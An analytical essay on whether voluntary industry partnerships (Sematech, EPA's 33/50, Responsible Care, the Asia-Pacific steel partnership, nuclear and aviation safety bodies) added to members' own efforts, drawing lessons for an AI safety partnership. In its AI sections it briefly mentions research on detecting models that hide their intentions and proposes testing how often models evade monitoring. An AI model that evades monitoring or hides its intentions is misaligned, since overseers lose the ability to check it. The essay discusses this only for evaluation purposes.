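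Japan also managed a project to have experts examine several working steel plants in China and India to find out where they wasted energy. Such an assessment is more useful to a plant manager than a handbook, because the advice concerns the manager's own equipment.

It is much harder to tell who adopted the technologies because of the partnership. A survey can show that a Chinese mill has heat-recovery equipment without showing why the mill bought it. Japanese companies were already transferring such equipment before the partnership existed. Okazaki's *Blast Furnace Hot Stove Heat Recovery Technology for Chinese Steel Industries* describes how Nippon Steel supplied energy-saving technology to Chinese steelmakers under an earlier Japanese government scheme, the Green Aid Plan. The technology recovers heat from the stoves that warm the air for a blast furnace.

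Fujiwara (2012), in *Sector-specific Activities as the Driving Force towards a Low-Carbon Economy*, reports on a study for the European Commission of participants in the partnership's activities. Most of them valued the information and contacts, and thought access to existing technology and know-how was beneficial. They named a lack of funding and of capacity to collect and manage data as barriers.

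Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism was a possible source of money. It let industrialised countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing ones. But Tezuka complains in *Climate Change Industry Approach* that it mostly turned down energy-saving projects and that its credits went largely to projects on other industrial gases. Tezuka worked for JFE Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, so he had a stake in the issue. If he was right, a mill in India could learn about a technology from the partnership but get no help from either scheme to buy it.

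Patents and competition probably limited sharing as well. The charter left intellectual property to be settled case by case, so members had no general right to use one another's inventions. Steelmakers compete across borders, and equipment that reduces a competitor's energy bill lets it make steel more cheaply. They therefore have good reason to share general advice freely, such as a handbook description of a machine, and charge for anything more valuable, such as the drawings.

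Okazaki and Yamaguchi (2011), in *Accelerating the transfer and diffusion of energy saving technologies steel sector experience*, concluded from the steel industry's experience that voluntary cooperation within an industry is an effective and politically feasible way to spread technology, as a complement to government policy. They know the subject well, but Okazaki had worked at Nippon Steel, which had technology to sell. They also make a stronger case that cooperation is feasible, since companies did cooperate, than they do about how much energy it saved.

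### The case for it and the case against

Supporters of the partnership pointed to Kyoto's weaknesses. Kellow, in *A new process for negotiating multilateral environmental agreements?*, noted that many people considered Kyoto a failure, especially since the United States and Australia had not ratified it and China and India were unwilling to accept future limits. A treaty that set no limits on these four countries, all members of the partnership, left much of the expected growth in emissions uncontrolled.

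Critics thought members had joined the partnership only because it required nothing of them. Resilience's *Business deal or bright idea?* (2006) describes sceptics who saw it as a "fig-leaf" for George W. Bush and John Howard. US Senator John McCain called it "a nice little public relations ploy". Environmental groups from the member countries asked their governments to add mandatory targets and financial incentives for clean technology.

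The supporters were right about participation. China and India together helped lead four of the eight task forces, and Japanese experts gained access to Chinese and Indian plants. However, neither country accepted any obligation.

The critics were right about money, and the European Commission's study is the best evidence because the complaint came from participants rather than opponents. They were also right that the partnership had no emissions caps, but it was designed to work without them. That is a flaw only if caps would have achieved more with the same countries, and several of those countries would not have accepted any.

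Kyoto's record was mixed at this stage. In 2006 Japan's emissions were 6.2% higher than in 1990, despite its promise to cut them by 6%. Japan's environment ministry nevertheless credited the treaty with prompting domestic policies that might have been impossible without a numerical target. The partnership set no such target for governments to base policies on.

The accusation that the partnership was a cover for refusing Kyoto is only partly convincing. The United States and Australia had rejected the treaty years before the partnership began, so it can't have caused their refusal. Membership also didn't stop Australia from ratifying Kyoto after a change of government in late 2007.

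McGee and Taplin make the accusation more carefully, arguing that the United States, Australia, Japan and Canada used the partnership to resist deeper emission cuts for rich countries after 2012. This fits what happened at the United Nations climate talks in Bali in December 2007, where the United States, Japan and Canada all initially opposed any numerical targets. But they might have done so without the partnership. Japanese industry, for example, had independently opposed carbon taxes and emissions trading. The partnership gave these governments an example of the alternative they preferred, which may have made their resistance easier to defend.

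Any voluntary scheme risks becoming an argument against mandatory rules if its members joined partly to avoid them.

### Whether it reduced emissions

No study appears to have estimated how much the partnership reduced emissions. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the partnership, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and van Asselt (2009) already expected that additional emission cuts would be hard to attribute to it. According to Fujiwara (2012), the seven governments considered the partnership's activities a success, but they were assessing their own work.

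China's steel industry shows why it is hard to attribute efficiency gains to the partnership. China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 already called for the industry to become 20% more energy-efficient. Its energy use relative to economic output fell by 1.8% in 2006, 3.7% in 2007 and 4.2% in 2008, and plant closures were a key reason for the improvement. The partnership was working with the same industry in those years. It was not responsible for all of the improvement, and nobody can tell from these figures whether it contributed at all.

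The partnership's effect also depends on when a mill would have bought the equipment anyway. Suppose a mill installs equipment in 2009 that avoids 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 20 years, or 200,000 tonnes in total. If a plant assessment persuaded the mill to buy it then instead of in 2012, the partnership added only three years of savings, or 30,000 tonnes. A good estimate would therefore require information about what the mill was planning before the experts arrived. The partnership could have recorded these plans at little extra cost, and compared the mills it assessed with similar ones that it didn't.

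Based on this record, I think the partnership had a small but probably nonzero effect on how soon some plants saved energy. The evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate, and there is even less evidence on whether governments or companies increased their total spending on clean technology.

### Why it closed and what continued

The partnership formally ended on 5 April 2011, and many of its projects ended with it. The closure received little press coverage. The governments called the work a success, so disappointing results were not the official reason for ending it.

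Politics is the most likely explanation for the partnership's end. The two leaders most associated with it, Howard in Australia and Bush in the United States, left office in 2007 and 2009. McGee and Taplin observed in 2009 that the partnership's approach was losing support in both countries as their new governments became more supportive of emission targets. The United States also ran the partnership's administration and chaired its main committee, so the partnership depended heavily on American interest. Its charter let members leave easily, which gave them no reason to save it.

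The power, cement and steel task forces were to continue under a new body, the Global Superior Energy Performance partnership. Japan had chaired two of the three. Its steel industry also continued to work directly with India. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the first of a series of joint meetings took place in November 2011, seven months after the Asia-Pacific partnership closed. The two sides drew up a list of technologies suited to Indian mills and assessed plants using an international standard.

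These meetings have lasted much longer than the partnership did. By the 2024 financial year there had been 13 in India and 17 in Southeast Asia, according to Nippon Steel's *Activities to Transfer and Diffuse Decarbonization Technologies Overseas*. Their methods are similar to the partnership's, but Japanese companies with equipment to sell might well have organised them without help from its seven governments. In slides on the International Energy Agency's website, the Japan Iron and Steel Federation, the industry's trade association, dates its own energy-saving work with China to 2005, before the partnership's launch in Sydney. Nippon Steel's transfers under the Green Aid Plan were earlier still.

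### How AI differs

The partnership's members were states, but the steelmakers owned most of the technology and decided what to buy, so a government could join without changing any company's budget. An AI partnership could instead sign up the developers that do the spending, which makes the American chemical industry's voluntary programmes a closer comparison. Its members would then be direct competitors, however, and they may be more reluctant than governments to share anything that helps a rival.

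The other difference is that efficient technology often pays for itself. Japanese industry made most of its efficiency gains in the 1970s, when oil prices soared, because saving energy saved money. A mill that ignores a profitable technology may not know about it, and a handbook or a visit from an expert can fix that. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, such as a test that catches expensive product failures. But much of it remains a cost even when a developer knows how to do it. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A partnership that only shared the design would save other developers some research, but they would still have to pay for the computing.

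## Sematech: shared research and members' own spending

Sematech was a research consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987 to catch up with Japan in manufacturing. It is a better test of additionality than the Asia-Pacific Partnership because its members were companies that paid dues, and many of them published their research spending. Economists could check whether companies that share research spend more or less of their own money on it. The best-known estimate is that members spent about $300 million a year less, but the evidence for it is weak.

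### Who joined and who paid

The 14 members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, accounted for about 80% of US chip-making capacity. They were losing to Japanese rivals that wasted fewer chips. In 1986 about 75% of Japanese chips passed their last electrical test before cutting and packaging, against 60% of American ones, according to figures in GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.

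Members paid 1% of their semiconductor sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, as Irwin and Klenow (1996) explain in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%. Companies that joined late also owed dues for every year since the founding, a rule meant to stop them from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded. Foreign-owned companies could not join. Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, which makes Sematech somewhat stricter than a purely non-binding partnership.

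The Defense Department, which worried about relying on foreign chips for weapons, matched the members' money.

| Year | Members paid ($ million) | Defense Department paid ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| 1989 | 104.7 | 104.7 |
| 1990 | 107.4 | 84.0 |
| 1991 | 102.5 | 104.6 |

These amounts are the yearly differences between GAO's running totals. The federal figure for 1990 is low because the government still owed $23.4 million at the end of that year. Federal funding ended in 1996. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore put the federal total at about $850 million.

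### The 1984 law on joint research

Competitors that discuss their research plans risk an antitrust suit, and in the United States a plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times its losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk by requiring courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. The Act also limits damages to actual losses if the venture has notified the government of its members and purpose. It doesn't protect competitors that use their meetings to fix prices.

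In 1993 Congress extended the law to joint production, and in 2004 to organisations that develop technical standards. The 2004 extension limits damages for those organisations but not for the companies taking part, which matters to AI developers worried about antitrust.

Moore recalled that before Sematech, antitrust fears had kept chip makers from talking openly except at certain conferences. Once they could talk, they found they were working on much the same problems. In many cases they had been guarding similar trade secrets, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

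Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the National Research Council discussion, thought Sematech would probably not have formed without the government, even if antitrust law had been no obstacle. Federal involvement made most companies feel that they couldn't risk being left out.

### From chip processes to equipment

Sematech originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, mainly on building and using its own factory in Austin, Texas. Members lent it about 220 employees, typically for two years. These employees helped develop better ways of making chips, then took what they learned back to their companies.

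The plan changed in 1989, when an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. Sematech feared that those suppliers would not survive. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, mostly through contracts with equipment and materials makers. It also developed a standard procedure for testing new machines and a method of calculating the full cost of owning a machine, which at least eight members adopted.

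The benefits of the new work were harder to reserve for members, since a better machine helps any chip maker that can buy it. At first Sematech made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members the machines it had helped develop. Suppliers and outsiders objected, and in 1991 Sematech replaced this rule with a right for members to order first. The president of VLSI Research, a market research company, warned that outsiders would free ride unless members got specific benefits.

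LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had moved from developing better chip-making processes to giving cash to equipment companies. Moore counted the lack of new American members among Sematech's disappointments. Free riding or the cost of dues could explain why companies didn't join. Most of the ten non-members that GAO interviewed said they were too small to afford the minimum dues.

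### Two hypotheses and one estimate

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about what Sematech did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to the others. Their total research spending then rises by at most the amount of their dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members had been paying separately for the same research and now fund it jointly, so their total spending falls.

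The study used the published accounts of 71 American companies classified as semiconductor businesses, covering 1970 to 1993. Only six were Sematech members, because chips were not the main business of other members, such as IBM and AT&T. Irwin and Klenow counted a member's dues as part of its research spending.

Members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, but this may partly reflect new companies that spent heavily on research. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual spending, age and previous year's spending, and for industry-wide conditions. After these adjustments, membership appeared to reduce research spending by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales.

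The $300 million figure assumes a reduction of 1.4% of sales for the members in the data, which had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991. Even with the government's $100 million or so added, total research spending would have been about $200 million lower than without Sematech.

Members' spending could have fallen this much even if Sematech's research was not a close substitute for their own. By Irwin and Klenow's formula, a fall of 1.4% of sales means that each dollar Sematech spent replaced less than nine cents of research at each member, or about $1.20 across all 14. Since the government paid half of Sematech's costs, each dollar of dues saved members about $2.40 in spending on their own research.

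Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 companies how Sematech had affected their research spending. Of the five that replied, two said it had let them spend less, three said it had made no difference to their total, and none said they had spent more. Even an unchanged total implies some crowding out, because dues paid out of a fixed research budget leave less for other projects. When GAO asked whether members would replace a cut in federal funding, Texas Instruments and AT&T both said that the money for higher dues would have to come from other work.

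### How reliable is the $300 million?

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalysed the data and found serious reporting errors. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and had overstated one result a hundredfold. When every company was given equal weight, the fall in research spending was actually only about 0.01% of sales. When larger companies were given more weight, it was 1.53%.

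The weighted result would mean a fall of about $320 million in 1991, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $110 million to $530 million. That interval covers only statistical uncertainty and assumes weighting by size is the right method.

The comparison group was also questionable. Only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, like the members, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad manufacturers, they estimated falls of 0.2% and 1.3% of sales, depending on the weighting, and could not statistically distinguish either from zero. They then added 46 companies and five more years of data, which made the estimates even less certain.

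Another problem is that the method measures only the gap in spending between members and non-members. If Sematech's progress had frightened outsiders into spending more, members would have appeared to cut back even if they hadn't.

Flamm and Wang still concluded that Sematech seemed to reduce members' research spending somewhat. The evidence that spending fell is better than the evidence on how much it fell, and little in either study suggests that members spent more.

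They also disputed what a fall in members' spending would prove. Sematech could have committed members to neglected research while saving them even more on duplicated work, so their total spending would fall even if both hypotheses were true. Shared research can also encourage private spending. Suppose two companies must each do $30 million of preliminary research before starting a $40 million project of their own that would bring in $60 million. Alone, each would spend $70 million to earn $60 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $55 million and both go ahead.

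### Whether members and the industry gained

Six members told GAO they were at least breaking even on Sematech. AT&T and Texas Instruments reported that they did not break even on an annual basis until 1991, while Harris and LSI Logic said their returns had fallen short. Intel, which invested about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production.

*Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, by Link and Finan, responded to a lack of detailed case studies of what members gained from such ventures. An earlier study by Link, Teece and Finan calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of completed Sematech projects. Flamm and Wang point out that that study did not measure how membership affected companies' own research spending or what society gained.

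The strongest evidence that members valued Sematech is that they kept paying after federal support ended, and paid more than before. But companies can value a consortium because it saves them money, so this doesn't show that Sematech increased research.

The American industry's recovery doesn't show whether Sematech worked, either. American chip makers stopped losing ground to Japan around the time Sematech began, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when Sematech had barely started. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called Sematech's record "a warning rather than a blueprint", while GAO could not say how much of the industry's improvement was due to Sematech.

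### Safety research that developers could buy once

A fall in members' spending is efficient if they had been paying several times for the same knowledge, but harmful if they had already been spending too little on research because rivals could use the results. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *Sematech* that a significant fraction of knowledge about making chips reaches other companies.

Test suites are the clearest AI example of duplicated work, and a common suite would resemble Sematech's standard procedure for testing machines. Suppose five developers each spend $10 million on building tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If they instead built one equally good suite together for $15 million, their combined safety spending would fall by $35 million with no loss of knowledge. Each developer would still have to run the tests on its own models. Some duplication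 is worth paying for, because separate teams make different mistakes, while a flaw in a shared suite would affect all five.

Safeguards specific to one model are different. A partnership could share the general method behind OpenAI's new detectors, for example, but each developer would still need to adapt it to its own models. If members then cut their own safeguard teams because they assumed the partnership's work was enough, their models would be less safe. But as in Flamm and Wang's argument, a shared method could also lower the cost enough for developers without such safeguards to add them.

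Crowding out would do the most harm in research that benefits every developer but few pay for, such as general methods for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions. Little of this research is duplicated, so a partnership needs to commit members to spending more on it. Sematech is weak evidence that dues lead members to spend more, even when a government matches the dues.

Sematech did not restrict members' research outside the consortium, and the developers in the test-suite example could likewise spend the $35 million they save on making models more capable. Rewarding only safety spending above the previous year's level would give them a reason to put the savings into other safety work, if someone could check their budgets.

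## Voluntary pollution programmes in the chemical industry

Outsiders can check American factories' pollution much more easily than companies' research budgets. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from factories that have at least ten full-time employees and handle large amounts of a listed chemical. Companies must report to this Toxics Release Inventory whether or not they join a voluntary programme, so economists have been able to compare members with non-members in two programmes, EPA's 33/50 and the industry trade association's Responsible Care. They disagree about whether 33/50 reduced pollution, while the evidence on Responsible Care is more consistent and less favourable.

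### The 33/50 programme

EPA started the 33/50 programme in 1991 to reduce releases of 17 high-priority chemicals, including benzene, toluene, lead and mercury. It aimed for national cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from a 1988 baseline of 1.496 billion pounds. According to the programme's final record (EPA, 1999), its main purpose was to show whether voluntary partnerships could bring faster cuts than regulation alone.

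EPA first invited about 500 companies with the largest releases, and by 1994 it had written to about 7,500. In all, 1,294 joined. They were 13% of eligible companies but accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases, because 64% of the largest polluters joined, compared with fewer than 14% of the others.

Companies chose their own goals. Amoco, an oil company, pledged to cut its releases from 10.6 million to 5.3 million pounds a year, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Majors Join Voluntary Emissions Cuts Project* reported. Other companies made general commitments without numerical targets. EPA did not penalise companies that dropped out or missed their goals. Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against the baseline, 186 fell short, and their combined releases were slightly higher in 1995 than in 1990.

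The official reward was publicity, most of it for joining rather than for cutting pollution. EPA named participants in its annual reports and sent each a certificate of appreciation for joining, with a further certificate for exceptional cuts (Vidovic and Khanna 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*). A company counted as a participant even if only one of its factories took part.

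Participants may also have received an unofficial reward. Innes and Sam (2008) found that regulators scrutinised them less, although EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from inspections and non-members no extra attention.

National releases reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early, and were 55% below the baseline in 1995.

### How much of the cut came from members

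Releases fell by 824 million pounds between 1988 and 1995. Of this reduction, 231 million pounds, or 28%, came before 1991, when EPA sent the first invitations. Between 1990 and 1995, companies that never joined cut another 187 million pounds, and participants cut 406 million pounds, about half of the total reduction.

GAO's *Toxic Substances* raised the same problem while the programme was still running. The total reduction then stood at 40%. GAO found that 40% of that reduction predated the programme and that non-participants had reported 26% of it. GAO also found it difficult to tell whether the reported reductions were valid and permanent, because companies supplied the figures themselves.

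Part of the rest of the reduction came from a US ban on producing one of the 17 chemicals, the ozone-depleting solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane. The ban took effect in 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. Releases of the solvent fell by 88%, which accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. Companies would have had to make most of that cut even without the voluntary programme.

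In reply, EPA reasonably pointed out that releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 47% between 1990 and 1995, while releases of other chemicals in the inventory fell by only 25%. Without the two ozone-depleting chemicals on the list, releases of the targeted chemicals still fell by 40%. In 1996, after the programme had ended, they fell by another 11%, while releases of the other chemicals barely changed. But EPA had chosen the targeted chemicals as priorities, so companies may have cut releases because they expected stricter rules for them.

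### Selection bias

Comparing members with non-members can give a misleading estimate of additionality because of selection bias, which arises when the companies that join already differ from those that don't.

Suppose ten companies each release 100 tonnes of a chemical. Five have already ordered cleaner equipment and will cut their releases by 40 tonnes whatever happens. The other five will cut theirs by 10 tonnes. Four companies that have ordered the equipment and one that hasn't then join a voluntary programme for the good publicity. Members cut their releases by an average of 34 tonnes and non-members by 16, so a simple comparison would suggest that the programme achieved a cut of 18 tonnes per member, even though it changed nothing.

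Something like this seems to have happened in 33/50. The table shows how fast each group was cutting pollution before and during the programme, based on EPA's totals (in millions of pounds).

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Average yearly cut, 1988–1990 | Average yearly cut, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 934.5 | 743.4 | 337.5 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants | 561.6 | 521.9 | 334.8 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

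If participants had cut only as fast as non-participants after 1990, they would have removed about 139 million pounds less. That difference is 17% of the headline reduction, and it probably still overstates the effect of 33/50, because participants were already cutting three times as fast as non-participants before EPA invited anyone to join. Both groups sped up after 1990, but non-participants sped up slightly more, by 4.9 percentage points a year against 3.8, so by this measure the programme achieved no extra reduction.

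This test is crude. Two years is a short time to establish a trend, and participants may have made their cheapest cuts by 1990, in which case even a steady pace would be an achievement. The test would also miss any effect on companies that did not join, for example if EPA's publicity persuaded some of them to cut pollution.

### Conflicting estimates of the effect of 33/50

Economists have tried to do better by adjusting for company size, past pollution, inspections and other reasons for joining. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that participation reduced toxic releases even after they corrected for selection. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 industry groups and attributed the fall between 1991 and 1995 to an independent trend. (Madhu Khanna,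 Damon's co-author, and Neha Khanna, Vidovic's, are different economists.)

Later studies still disagreed, even though they used data on individual factories, which should be more accurate because a large company can have both clean and dirty sites. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found no overall benefit, but lacked records of which factories took part and had to assume that every factory of a participating company did. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants, although the effect was weaker with company-level participation data.

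Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study also used factory-level records, but compared factories only within participating companies. Among 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies, those that had made their own commitment did no better than similar ones that hadn't. All of a company's factories shared its good publicity, so the comparison shows what a commitment achieves without a reward of its own. It is less useful for judging 33/50 as a whole, because if a company met its pledge by cleaning up a factory that had made no separate commitment, that cut would make the programme look less effective.

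Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed as well as total releases. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* estimates that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution, after adjusting for selection. On balance, 33/50 may have sped up cuts at some factories, but the headline figure of 55% is almost no help in estimating by how much.

### Responsible Care

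In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that people who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's reputation was therefore a public good shared by its companies, and careless companies could free ride on careful ones.

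The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

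Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel members, but had not expelled any for failing to follow the code. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also made it risky for competitors to punish one another.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's pollution from its size and branch of the industry, and judged the plant by whether it polluted more or less than predicted.

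Members were dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That method controls for lasting differences between companies, but its estimate comes only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members might also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their pollution more carefully.

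The industry as a whole began to improve faster after 1990, and its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, a longer period, and dealt with selection more directly. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains that selection can bias results in either direction. Companies that were going to improve anyway may join, which makes a programme look better than it is, but companies that find pollution hard to cut may also join to get advice, which makes it look worse.

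The researchers looked for something that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana where nothing else has changed. Comparing the Louisiana plant with similar plants owned by non-members gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too.

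Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline.

King and Lenox suggest why a safety code might make its members perform worse. Joining could act as a "smoke screen" that hides the differences between companies, so a poor performer faces less pressure to improve. It could also serve as insurance, since a company sued after an accident could point out that it followed accepted practice. Neither study shows that managers reasoned this way.

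### What outside certification changed

The association announced a tougher version of Responsible Care in 2002. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that by then government rules covered 75% of the original code's activities, up from 13% in 1988. Members were therefore already legally required to do most of what was in the code.

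From 2005, members had to get certified by independent auditors, who visited their headquarters and some of their plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first audits and must renew their certificates every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but not that its emissions are low, so a heavily polluting plant with a well-documented system can pass.

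The starting date let researchers measure how members' pollution changed after 2005 and subtract the change at non-members' plants over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. In their published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied it to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

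Certification has a better record outside Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful comparisons in which factories certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 certifies management systems rather than emissions, so the type of audit can't fully explain Responsible Care's disappointing results.

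The association's own figures don't show whether Responsible Care reduces pollution. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 audited facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The previous year's edition showed a 2% rise since 2017, along with a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. Neither edition's headline figures compare members with non-members.

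### Which incentives worked

An incentive can persuade companies to join without persuading them to pollute less, and the evidence on joining is much better.

Khanna and Damon found that public recognition gave companies a strong incentive to join 33/50, as did the prospect of avoiding legal liability and the cost of future regulation. Well-known companies were also more likely to belong to Responsible Care, which fits the idea that customers' opinions matter. But customers could see a company's membership more easily than its emissions, so a company could get much of the benefit by joining and doing little else.

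Peer pressure has the weakest record. Members of the chemical association did not improve faster than non-members, even though the association considered peer pressure its best tool and executives from poorly performing companies could expect to be embarrassed in closed meetings.

The background threat of regulation clearly affected membership. Vidovic and Khanna's review of factory studies shows that plants with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join 33/50. The threat's effect on pollution is harder to see, because a new rule would apply to members and non-members alike. If the threat led both groups to cut pollution, comparing them would show no difference.

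The same problem affects public emissions data, which probably did more than either programme. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, in the magazine Resources, describes an advertisement that named large polluters. Companies featured prominently in it immediately went to EPA and promised to improve. Total releases of the chemicals that factories reported throughout the period fell by 43% between 1988 and 1995, including at companies outside 33/50. Disclosure didn't cause all of that decline, since air pollution rules were also tightening, but it put pressure on companies that had no interest in a certificate.

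King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government rules, together with impartial checks on compliance. Responsible Care had impartial checks from 2005, but they covered procedures rather than pollution.

### What an evaluation of AI developers would need

A similar study of an AI safety partnership would most need a public baseline of each developer's safety investment from before the partnership was announced. Developers that start counting only after they join can choose a low starting point or relabel existing work. EPA avoided this problem because companies had filed their 1988 reports before 33/50 existed. Two or three years of earlier figures would be better than one, since they would also show which developers were already increasing their spending.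 Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one July week is a start, but it covers too short a period to show a trend.

Developers outside the partnership would have to report too, because otherwise the partnership could claim credit for its members' entire increase in safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members raise safety's share of their research computing from 6% to 9% while outsiders raise theirs from 4% to 6%. The members' share rises by 3 percentage points, but the outsiders' share rises by 2 points without the partnership, so at most 1 point of the members' increase appears to be due to it.

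Voluntary reporting probably isn't good enough for tracking safety spending. Vidovic and Khanna cite research on American greenhouse gas reports which found that companies disclosed their reductions strategically. Safety spending is also harder to define than a pound of benzene, so a government or independent auditor would need to set the definition in advance and check what developers count towards it. Scoring developers on whether they keep their pledges would not be a substitute, because they can pledge to do what they had already planned.

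An evaluator should also measure results, such as how often models evade monitoring in a standard test. Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems, but the certification had no detectable effect on emissions. A partnership that certified only a developer's safety procedures could have the same problem.

Even with perfect data, there are too few frontier developers for the methods that worked on thousands of factories. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies. If five joined a partnership and four didn't, one company's change of strategy could hide any effect of the partnership. Evaluators could learn more by following individual research teams and making comparisons within companies, as Vidovic and Khanna did with factories. A partnership without enough computing power for every eligible team could choose by lottery which teams receive it first, then compare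 how much safety work the winners and losers do. Selection bias would be less of a concern because chance, rather than enthusiasm, would decide which teams got the help.

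## Safety partnerships in nuclear power and airlines

American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors watch reactor crews at work and score each plant, whereas Responsible Care's auditors checked whether chemical companies had safety procedures. American aviation has a looser partnership, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which companies, unions and government agencies choose safety measures together and adopt them voluntarily. Supporters credit both partnerships with large safety improvements, but both industries also had a regulator that could stop a company from operating, so it is hard to tell how much the partnerships achieved.

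### Who joined the nuclear institute

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Their dues cover most of its annual budget of about $110 million, or roughly $5 million per member, according to INPO's own account in NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. (NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses and inspects American reactors.) Members also lend INPO about a third of its technical employees, for 18 to 24 months each, and INPO expected another 650 people to take short assignments in 2025.

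INPO members get inspections, training, early warning of problems at other plants, and access to insurance. They commit to more than chemical companies did under Responsible Care. INPO expects them to deal with every weakness its inspectors find and to report incidents promptly. When it issues either of its two most serious kinds of warning, members must act on the recommendations. Courts don't enforce these duties, but INPO can impose its own sanctions, which makes it a self-regulatory body rather than a loose partnership.

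### How a peer inspection works

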